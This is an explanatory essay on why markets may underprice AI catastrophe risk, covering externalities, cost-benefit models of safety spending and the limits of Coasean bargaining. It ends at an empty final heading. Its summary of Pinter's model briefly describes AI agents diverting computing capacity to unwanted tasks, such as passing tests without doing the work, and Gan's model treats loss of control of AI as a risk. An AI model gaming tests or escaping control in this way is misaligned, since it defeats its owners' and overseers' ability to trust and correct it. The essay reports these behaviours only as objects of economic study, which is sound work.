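# Why Markets May Underprice the Risk of an AI Catastrophe

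## What it means for a catastrophe to be underpriced

Developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They choose how much to spend on keeping those models from causing harm. This spending includes money, computing power, staff time and delay, since a month of extra testing can cost a developer a month of sales. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers argue that developers, left to their own incentives, will spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes. They compare the losses a catastrophe would cause the firm responsible with the losses it would cause everybody. Their argument does not depend on anyone at these companies being careless or malicious.

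### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on other people and isn't reflected in the prices the decision-maker faces. For example, someone in California who takes up driving pays for a car, fuel and insurance, but also adds to traffic, which causes other people to have more accidents. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) uses data on state-average insurance premiums and claims to estimate that a typical additional driver in California raises the insurance costs of the state's other drivers by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year. The new driver doesn't pay for this increase, so a person who gains $500 a year from driving, after paying their own costs, will drive even though everyone else together loses several times that amount.

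Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that people do too much of an activity when its private cost is lower than its social cost, the total cost to everyone. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments make people internalise the harm they do to others, meaning bear its cost and so take it into account, through a tax equal to that harm. Bargaining between those who cause the harm and those who suffer it can sometimes achieve the same result, but under conditions that catastrophic risk rarely meets.

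Much of the harm from products is not an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, and that a maker of dangerous products loses its reputation. Markets then reward safety. Their example of the limit to this incentive is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside it. The pedestrians are not customers, so they cannot push the maker toward safety by refusing to buy.

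AI products cause both sorts of harm. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models errors of this size and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, and competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because its customers' fees do not reflect the full value of a safer model. AI companies therefore have some reason to care about safety, and the case for underpricing has to be about harms that look more like the pedestrian's than the customer's.

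### Survivable and extinction-level catastrophes

A survivable catastrophe is one that causes losses on the scale of a pandemic or a war, but after which courts, markets and most people still exist. For example, an AI model could help a terrorist group make and release a pathogen that kills millions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

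An extinction-level catastrophe kills or permanently disempowers humanity, so nobody can sue, pay or collect afterwards. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider such scenarios implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time.

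Title 6 of the U.S. Code makes a similar distinction. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and separately defines global catastrophic risk in terms of events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. The economic distinction is slightly different because it depends on whether institutions survive. They might or might not survive a pathogen, and the same is true of a loss of control over AI, if people regained control after great harm.

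The distinction matters because markets and courts could mostly make a firm care about a disaster through what happens afterwards. Victims sue, insurers pay out and raise their premiums, customers leave, the share price falls, and investors who bet on the disaster collect their winnings. A firm that expects these consequences has a reason to take precautions now, but they can follow only a survivable catastrophe, and perhaps only in part, because none of them can happen after extinction. Anyone making an argument about incentives therefore has to specify which class of catastrophe it covers, since an argument that is sound for one may fail completely for the other.

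*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes catastrophic AI risk as a negative externality that developers do not bear. It draws a related distinction between harms that a firm could compensate and "uninsurable" ones, where paying damages would bankrupt the firm or the legal system would no longer function. Many survivable catastrophes would be uninsurable in this sense, since the damages could bankrupt the firm even if the rest of the world carried on.

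Extinction also differs from the driving example in that the people who cause it die too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the conventional externality, where a third party bears the entire cost, with a race to build advanced AI, where the downside hits all the competitors equally. Because their own lives are at stake, a developer's executives, staff and shareholders have a reason to be cautious even without a court to enforce it. The externality is the loss to everyone else, which is still nearly all of the total.

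### The benchmark

To say that firms spend "too little" requires a standard for the right amount. The standard here comes from the economics of accidents, in the version that Shavell (2005) gives in *Liability for Accidents*. Write s for safety spending and p(s) for the probability of a catastrophe once someone has spent that much. More spending lowers the probability, though each further dollar lowers it by less. The decision-maker picks the s that makes this sum as small as possible:

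s + p(s) × (loss borne)

The decision-maker weighs the cost of precaution against the expected loss. The expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss borne, which is the part of the catastrophe's cost that the decision-maker would itself suffer. Another dollar of precaution is worth spending only if it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

A catastrophe is underpriced when the firm's best choice of s is smaller than society's. Society bears the whole loss, so its best choice of s takes all of that loss into account, while a firm counts only the part it bears itself. Shavell shows that an injurer who must always pay for the full harm faces the same sum as society and therefore makes the same choice.

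This standard allows some risk, because at some point society too would stop spending to reduce it. The standard also assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 as equal to losing $1 for certain. Most people would pay extra to avoid a gamble with enormous stakes, so the best level of spending for society is probably higher than the standard implies.

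### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the comparison works. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 2 per cent, each $10 billion of safety spending halves whatever risk remains, and the total loss would be $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. (How much preventing a real catastrophe would be worth is a separate question, and the answer may be far higher.)

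Steady halving has a simple formula, p(s) = p0·e^(−ks), where p0 is the starting risk and k measures how well the spending works. If $10 billion halves the risk, k is ln 2 divided by $10 billion, and 1/k is about $14.4 billion. Now put this into the sum above. An extra dollar reduces the expected loss by k·p0·e^(−ks) × (loss borne), and spending should stop when that equals one dollar. Solving for s gives

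best spending = (1/k) · ln(k · p0 · loss borne)

and the risk that remains is 1/(k · loss borne). If k · p0 · loss borne is less than 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the best spending is zero.

| Loss borne by the decision-maker | Best spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion (the whole loss) | about $71 billion | 0.014% | about $14 billion |
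| $1 trillion | about $4.7 billion | 1.4% | about $1.4 trillion |
| Under about $720 billion | nothing | 2% | $2 trillion |

The middle row could describe a firm worth $1 trillion that would lose everything. Its first dollar of safety spending reduces society's expected losses by about $139 but its own by only $1.39. The firm spends the amount that is best for itself, but this is about $66 billion less than society would choose and leaves the risk 100 times as high. A firm worth $500 billion would rationally spend nothing.

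Because the formula uses a logarithm, the spending figures are less sensitive to the invented loss than one might expect. Halving the loss borne lowers the best spending by exactly $10 billion, as long as the result stays above zero. If the catastrophe cost $50 trillion instead of $100 trillion, society should spend $61 billion, which is still far more than the firm would spend. The remaining risk is much more sensitive, because it doubles each time the loss borne halves.

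The result depends more heavily on the assumption that safety spending works. If halving the risk cost more than about $1.4 trillion, society's best choice, like the firm's, would be to spend nothing. Low spending is therefore evidence of underpricing only if there are useful precautions left to buy.

How much a firm spends also depends on whether it cares only about its own losses. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, treat the purely profit-driven firm as a kind of worst case and say they do not find it plausible, since the people who run, fund and staff companies care what their products do to others. In the example, if the $1 trillion firm counted other people's losses at one cent on the dollar, its best spending would roughly triple, to about $15 billion, which is still only about a fifth of what would be best for society.

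Each mechanism in the economic case for underpricing changes one term of this comparison. The firm bears less of the loss when the harm falls on third parties, and bankruptcy caps its loss at what it owns. Short horizons and high discount rates reduce the weight it gives to losses that are years away. Managers who neglect rare events underestimate p0, and because the formula multiplies p0 by the loss, believing the risk is a tenth of its true size cuts spending as much as bearing a tenth of the loss. When several developers could cause the same disaster, each dollar one firm spends removes less of the total risk, which amounts to a lower k, and the firm may lose its lead while it spends time on testing. If rivals can copy its safety research, part of the reduction in risk happens at other firms, and the firm doesn't count it. And if outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a careless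 one, they can't reward the careful one, so each dollar of safety spending has a higher net cost to the firm.

### How much direct evidence there is

The benchmark shows what would follow if developers bore only a small part of the loss, but few people have directly studied whether they actually underspend. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction. They give two main reasons: many potential harms fall on third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

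The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged the lack of evidence more plainly, describing direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking". It relied instead on economic theory and on examples from other industries, such as early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures when profit margins were thin. It also gave the counterargument that a developer with a long view might invest more in safety to protect its users' trust. Neither edition estimates the size of the shortfall in safety investment.

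Economists have since started to model the problem, and their models do not all reach the same conclusion. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners never wanted, such as passing a test without doing the work. More diversion across the economy raises the probability of a loss that hits everyone. Each investor takes that probability as given and ignores their own contribution to it, so in an economy with one sector, investors can build too much AI capacity. With two sectors, they can instead build too little. In one numerical example, expanding AI capacity in one sector raises prices in the other, which leads the AI agents there to return capacity to useful work, and total diversion falls.

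Pinter also considers verification, which is what owners spend to keep their AI agents on task and is close to safety spending in the benchmark. If AI capacity stays the same, more verification does not always leave people better off, because wages rise and make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification can help. Pinter had to ask frontier language models for plausible parameter values to estimate the size of these effects. Under their central values, there was little diversion and little added danger from the common risk for now, but losses were much greater in the adverse scenarios.

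## What preventing an AI catastrophe is worth to society

The $100 trillion loss in the worked example was invented. A better estimate has to start with the people a catastrophe would kill, since their lives would make up most of the loss. Economists have a standard way to value small changes in the risk of death.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, economists estimate these amounts by looking at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, by looking at purchases such as smoke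 alarms, or by asking people directly.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI. U.S. agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum is so large because avoiding the risk protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and real precautions would remove only some of it.

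At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, or 33 times the loss in the worked example. Using this larger loss in the same formula raises the best amount for society to spend from $71 billion to about $122 billion. The method is limited because it relies on people's choices about small risks. Those choices show what people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, but few could pay $5 million to avoid a 50 per cent chance.

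Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to the paper at a 2025 conference in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari objects that Covid deaths were plain to see and the costs well defined, while the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its dangers are more predictable, and the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent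 of GDP on preventing them.

### Jones's model

The model has one representative person, who divides an income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The benchmark's rule for when to stop spending applies here too. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the rule becomes

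s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness) × (risk) × (value of life ÷ a year's consumption)

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000), society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk.

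A fuller answer needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones uses the steady halving from the worked example, except that some risk remains however much people spend. Jones then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which computes the best level of spending for 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with every value in each assumption's range equally likely.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
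|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the catastrophe happens or doesn't (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across the simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. These figures exclude any value people place on future generations. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the average rises to 18.4 per cent.

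Many AI researchers would consider a range of 0 to 2 per cent too low. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Those answers are not forecasts for a single decade, though, and Lashkari warns that question wording and respondents' overconfidence can bias the results of such surveys. When Jones lets the risk range up to 10 per cent, the best level of spending averages 20.7 per cent of GDP and is zero in only 12.8 per cent of runs.

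### Why a third of the runs give zero

As in the worked example, the best spending is zero if even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.6. The value of life falls from 180 years of consumption to about 120, because people will be ten years older by then and because of discounting. Removing half of a 1 per cent risk is worth 0.5 per cent of that. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending pays. If the starting risk were 0.1 per cent, the left side would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero. The zeros therefore come from runs in which the risk is small, little of it is removable, or money does little to remove it.

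The baseline result seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. As Jones notes in slides from August 2025, spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, less than half of a year's consumption. Yet the optimal choice in the model is to spend about 1.6 years of GDP over the decade to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, where the formula uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost.

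If both sides count all ten years, T drops out and the test becomes ξ × WTP < 1. The baseline value falls from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. Across Jones's ranges, the share of runs in which it is zero rises from a third to about 85 per cent.

This correction doesn't change the value of life, but it makes the conclusion depend much more on how much each dollar reduces the risk. Counting only the benefit to Americans, spending $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $100 billion lowers it by only about 0.0012 points. If the starting risk were 5 per cent, the same money would lower it by about 0.006 points, and the benefits would be about twice the cost. The spending would also be worthwhile if the first precautions were a few times more effective than the curve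 implies, which is plausible if developers have not yet taken the cheapest ones. Jones listed the effectiveness of this spending as an open question in July 2025.

### Rare outcomes and the expected loss

An AI catastrophe is a tail risk, meaning an outcome that is rare but so large that it makes up much of the expected loss. Suppose that one kind of accident kills 1,000 people and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, while another kills 8 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance. The first causes 100 expected deaths a year and the second causes 8,000. Ignoring the second because it is unlikely would leave out almost 99 per cent of the expected deaths.

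Rare, very large losses can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−a), a pattern known as a power law. The worst 1 per cent of events then account for a fraction 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of the expected loss. This is 10 per cent if a is 2 and 46 per cent if a is 1.2. If a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. A short record of past accidents can look much the same in these cases, because it will probably contain none of the largest events.

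In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman took this idea to its limit in work on climate change. His "dismal theorem" assumes that people must estimate how variable future consumption will be from limited data. Their uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail, which means that the probability of a fall in consumption shrinks slowly as the fall gets larger. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. This value rises faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today to secure a little for the future.

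Economists including William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied that the infinity comes from assuming an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. People accept small risks of death in return for higher pay, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad, and nobody can pay more than they have. If the possible loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, but the theorem still shows that the answer may depend heavily on where the ceiling is. Jones's model has a ceiling because each person's loss from extinction is limited to the value of their remaining life.

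*Averting Catastrophes* (Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, 2015) shows that projects to avert different catastrophes can each be worth paying for alone but not together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would give up 40 per cent of their consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and that averting each costs 35 per cent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but paying for both would leave people with only 42 per cent of their consumption (0.65 × 0.65). In the paper's model, with a conventional degree of risk aversion, averting neither would be better than averting both, and averting just one would be best. A government therefore can't evaluate AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately and then add up the budgets. This matters a lot if safety costs 15 per cent of GDP, but very little if it costs a third of 1 per cent.

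### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit methods of U.S. agencies to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

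Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays all the costs at once, while the benefits come ten years later and are discounted at 7 per cent a year. The benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations count for nothing.

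Most of the inputs are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 points, so they are assuming that money is about 20 times as effective as it is on that curve. Their package also covers nuclear war and pandemics, where governments have more precautions to buy. The AI part is cheap, so it needs to achieve very little. By their method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

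The case becomes stronger if future people count. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gave a lecture in May 2026 that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh writes society's welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

which adds up the benefits of consumption over all future time, discounted at the rate ρ. The term S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or pandemic lowers c_t for some years, after which it can recover. Extinction sets S_t to zero for good, so the loss includes everything that would have followed. Whether this makes extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone alive depends on whether people who would never be born count as having lost something, and philosophers disagree about that. Leigh takes the size of the spending from Jones, so the lecture isn't independent evidence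 for those figures.

Justin Wolfers, another economist, makes a simpler argument from the size of the stakes. *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026) responds to the worry that slowing AI down would endanger the huge sums invested in it. Wolfers accepts that investors might lose trillions of dollars, but points out that this is only a year or two of GDP growth, while the benefits and dangers of AI run to quadrillions or quintillions. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, so reaching quintillions requires placing some value on future people or on a much richer future. Large stakes don't justify every precaution, though. At the same value per life, a loss of $1 trillion is worth it to Americans only if it lowers their risk of death by at least about 0.03 percentage points.

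### What society gives up by being careful

AI could also save lives, which greatly increases the risk people would accept in an earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). The paper considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. In Jones's summary, people would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction if they valued every doubling of their consumption equally. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, as many economists assume, the acceptable risk drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already rich gain more from extra years of life than from extra things. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even these cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

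Somebody who would accept a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits would still pay a good deal to reduce it to 24 per cent, so accepting the risk is consistent with spending on safety. Willingness to accept the risk matters more when the precaution is to delay AI. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would halve that number, a year's delay would result in about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4 per cent of the world's population. If we count only people now alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is over 100 times the reduction that justifies spending $100 billion.

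Lashkari doubts that anyone can separate the two choices so neatly, since most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it or what form it takes. Lashkari also argues that people who don't trust any single estimate of the risk may prefer to prepare for the worst plausible one, and would then spend more than Jones calculates. Lashkari adds that society can adjust its spending as it adopts AI and learns about the danger, whereas the person in Jones's model decides only once.

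### Current spending and what more might buy

Nobody has published a reliable total for what developers spend on safety, and Jones also listed this as an open question. One of the few recent figures appears in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan cites Anthropic as the source for an estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power during one week of 2026. The estimate is very rough because it covers only one company and one week, and leaves out salaries and the cost of delays. It depends, too, on what counts as safety research, since some of that work also makes models more capable.

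Lashkari put AI investment at about 1 per cent of U.S. GDP in 2025. If 6 per cent of that investment had gone to safety, the total would have been roughly 0.06 per cent of GDP, or about $17 billion. That is probably generous, because the 6 per cent figure covers only research computing. Investment has grown since then. Jones considers spending $100 billion a year on safety, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, easy to justify, though that depends on what the extra money would buy.

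Gan models what extra computing power for safety might achieve. A developer initially devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 per cent to making them safer and 45 per cent to serving customers. Its models go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each unit of knowledge lowers the hazard by the same proportion. The hazard is the probability of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power. The other half depends on dedicated computing power but has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

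With no extra safety work, the probability of losing control of AI is 75 per cent. Raising the share of computing power used for safety to a constant 14.8 per cent, all taken from customers, lowers it to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent for the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period. More than a third of computing power goes to safety at first, and the share falls back to 5 per cent about halfway through the advance in capability. Customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18-month period. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

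These probabilities come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and were not estimated from data. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research by assuming that an initial 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. That makes safety research highly productive from the start, whereas in Jones's baseline spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk.

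## Harm to third parties and why bargaining does not price it

Economists have included the gap between a firm's own losses and society's in a model of AI adoption. According to a famous argument, private bargaining could close that gap.

### Firms that adopt a risky technology too early

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the industries that have already switched cannot switch back. They keep doing damage, which grows as the technology improves.

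Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A planner who cares about everybody lets an industry switch only once the extra output outweighs the expected damage. Firms make the same calculation, but they count only the damage they bear themselves. In each year before the disaster, a firm that has switched leaves out

(chance of a disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (total damage − damage borne)

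where the damage includes all later years, discounted to the present. A tax of this amount would make the firm switch at the right time. Without the tax, it switches too early.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the technology has disastrous uses starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Firms bear all of it in the least harmful industry but only 45 per cent in the most harmful one. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the last industry should switch to the new one after about 43 years, but firms finish switching after about 30. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, the figures are about 59 and 40 years. Faster growth justifies a longer wait because it also increases the damage. A firm that bore none of the damage would switch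 almost at once.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Those platforms might adopt AI first, even if it would be better for society if they adopted it last.

The model covers firms that use AI, not the developers that build it, and assumes that the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use AI safely, which would favour some early experiments. They measure damage in lost output, so the model fits survivable catastrophes better than extinction.

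### Coase's argument

The firms in this model never make deals with the people they endanger. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that such deals could solve the problem without a tax. In its example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. Suppose the third steer would earn the rancher $2. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping the third steer loses $1, so the rancher keeps two. If not, the farmer can offer the rancher $2.50 to give it up, and the rancher is better off accepting. The herd is the same size either way, and the law decides only who pays whom. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

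Coase called the assumption that deals cost nothing "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the example, the two neighbours gain only $1 between them from getting rid of the steer. If a deal costs more than that to arrange, the outcome depends on who held the right to begin with. A liable rancher still gives up the steer, since that requires no deal, but a rancher who isn't liable keeps it.

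Bargaining works only if the law settles who holds the relevant right and everyone affected can take part. They must be honest enough about what avoiding the harm is worth to them, and able to pay or receive that amount. Both sides must also be able to enforce the deal. None of these conditions fully holds for an AI catastrophe.

### Who holds the right and who must agree

Developers don't generally need permission from the people their models might endanger. Courts usually award damages for harm that has happened, not for exposure to a small risk of it. Before a catastrophe, a developer is in much the same position as the rancher who isn't liable. Victims might be able to sue for compensation after a survivable catastrophe, but that right wouldn't let them refuse the risk beforehand.

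Suppose the law did give everyone a right to refuse. A developer would need the consent of 8 billion people, and if one in a million refused at any price, 8,000 people could each block the project. People willing to accept payment would also have a reason to hold out for more, because each would have a veto.

If developers keep the right to impose the risk, the public has to organise and pay them to stop. Agreements among many people can fail even when negotiating is free. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* describes a 1981 result by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen about deals among three parties. Two of them may agree to pay the third, but the third can then offer one of the two a better private deal, and the original agreement collapses.

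### Free-riding on whoever pays

Suppose that a fund of $100 billion, or about $300 per American, would persuade developers to take precautions that lower every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth $1,000 per person, more than three times its cost. But someone who claims not to care about AI risk saves $300 and hardly changes the chance that the fund reaches its target. The precautions protect people whether or not they pay, so everyone has a reason to free-ride by letting others pay.

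Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups that must agree unanimously to approve a proposal, where each person alone knows how much approval is worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent of one another, the probability that the group reaches an efficient agreement to approve approaches zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that approval would be best for the group as a whole.

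*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) uses a town with a polluting factory to explain why bargaining does not price harm to third parties. If the factory has the right to pollute, residents understate how much they dislike pollution so that they can pay less toward a deal to reduce it. In a small town, a resident who does this might ruin the deal, but in a large town that danger almost disappears, while the resident saves just as much money. Giving the residents the right to clean air doesn't solve the problem, because they then exaggerate their dislike to get more compensation, and the factory can't pay them all and still make a profit.

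The theorem's weak point is its assumption that people's values are independent, since people's fears about AI come partly from the same news and the same experts. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) shows that when values are correlated, even a very large group can reach the efficient outcome. A mediator can use everyone else's answers to judge a person's likely true value, which reduces what it must pay people to answer honestly. This is a serious limit on the theorem. But the paper studies a factory that compensates residents and whose revenue grows in proportion to their number, and the solution needs a mediator that can run large surpluses and deficits. A voluntary campaign to pay developers to be careful has no such mediator, though a government could perhaps act as one.

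### Payments that people cannot make

People who aren't born yet can neither pay a developer nor demand compensation. How much this matters depends on how much weight they deserve. If AI would halve the number of deaths each year, people alive today should accept a delay of only about two and a half years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a utilitarian calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the same reduction may justify a delay of over 10 million years. Few people would act on that number, but it shows that even a perfect bargain among the living could differ greatly from one that included future generations.

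People alive today can offer only what they have, so someone who earns $2,000 a year can't easily pay $300 towards a safety fund, however much they want to live. For large risks, this limits almost everyone. A person with $50,000 can pay at most $50,000 to avoid certain death, but might not accept death for any amount of money. The herd in Coase's example is the same size under both liability rules partly because the sums involved are small compared with what the neighbours own.

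When the stakes are high, the outcome of bargaining can depend on who holds the right at the start. At $10 million a life, a 1 per cent risk of extinction costs Americans $33 trillion in total. If Americans held the right to refuse, no developer could afford to buy their consent in cash, although some Americans might accept the risk in return for AI's other benefits, such as better medicine. If the developer held the right to proceed, Americans could not raise close to $33 trillion to pay it to stop.

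The timing of compensation is also a problem. A rancher who is liable for crop damage pays after the cattle have trampled the crops. A developer could likewise pay after a survivable catastrophe, up to the value of its assets, but it would have to compensate people for extinction in advance, when they still disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the risk at 0.01 per cent will offer far less than people who put it at 5 per cent would accept.

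### Promises and threats

A farmer who pays a rancher to keep only two steers can check by counting them. Someone who pays a developer not to train a dangerous model has to find out what is happening inside its data centres, and the developer has an incentive to take the money and continue in secret. Its researchers could also leave and start another company that would not be bound by the agreement.

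Paying companies not to build dangerous AI systems can itself create danger. Coase recognised that a rancher might enlarge the herd to get a larger payment for reducing it, but he thought this would happen only before an agreement and would not affect the herd's size in the long run. That is reasonable for cattle, because a few extra steers trample only a few more crops in the meantime. But if a company starts building a dangerous AI system to make its threat believable, the catastrophe could happen before anybody reaches an agreement. Paying that company to stop would also encourage other companies to begin building such systems.

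### AI agents that bargain for everyone

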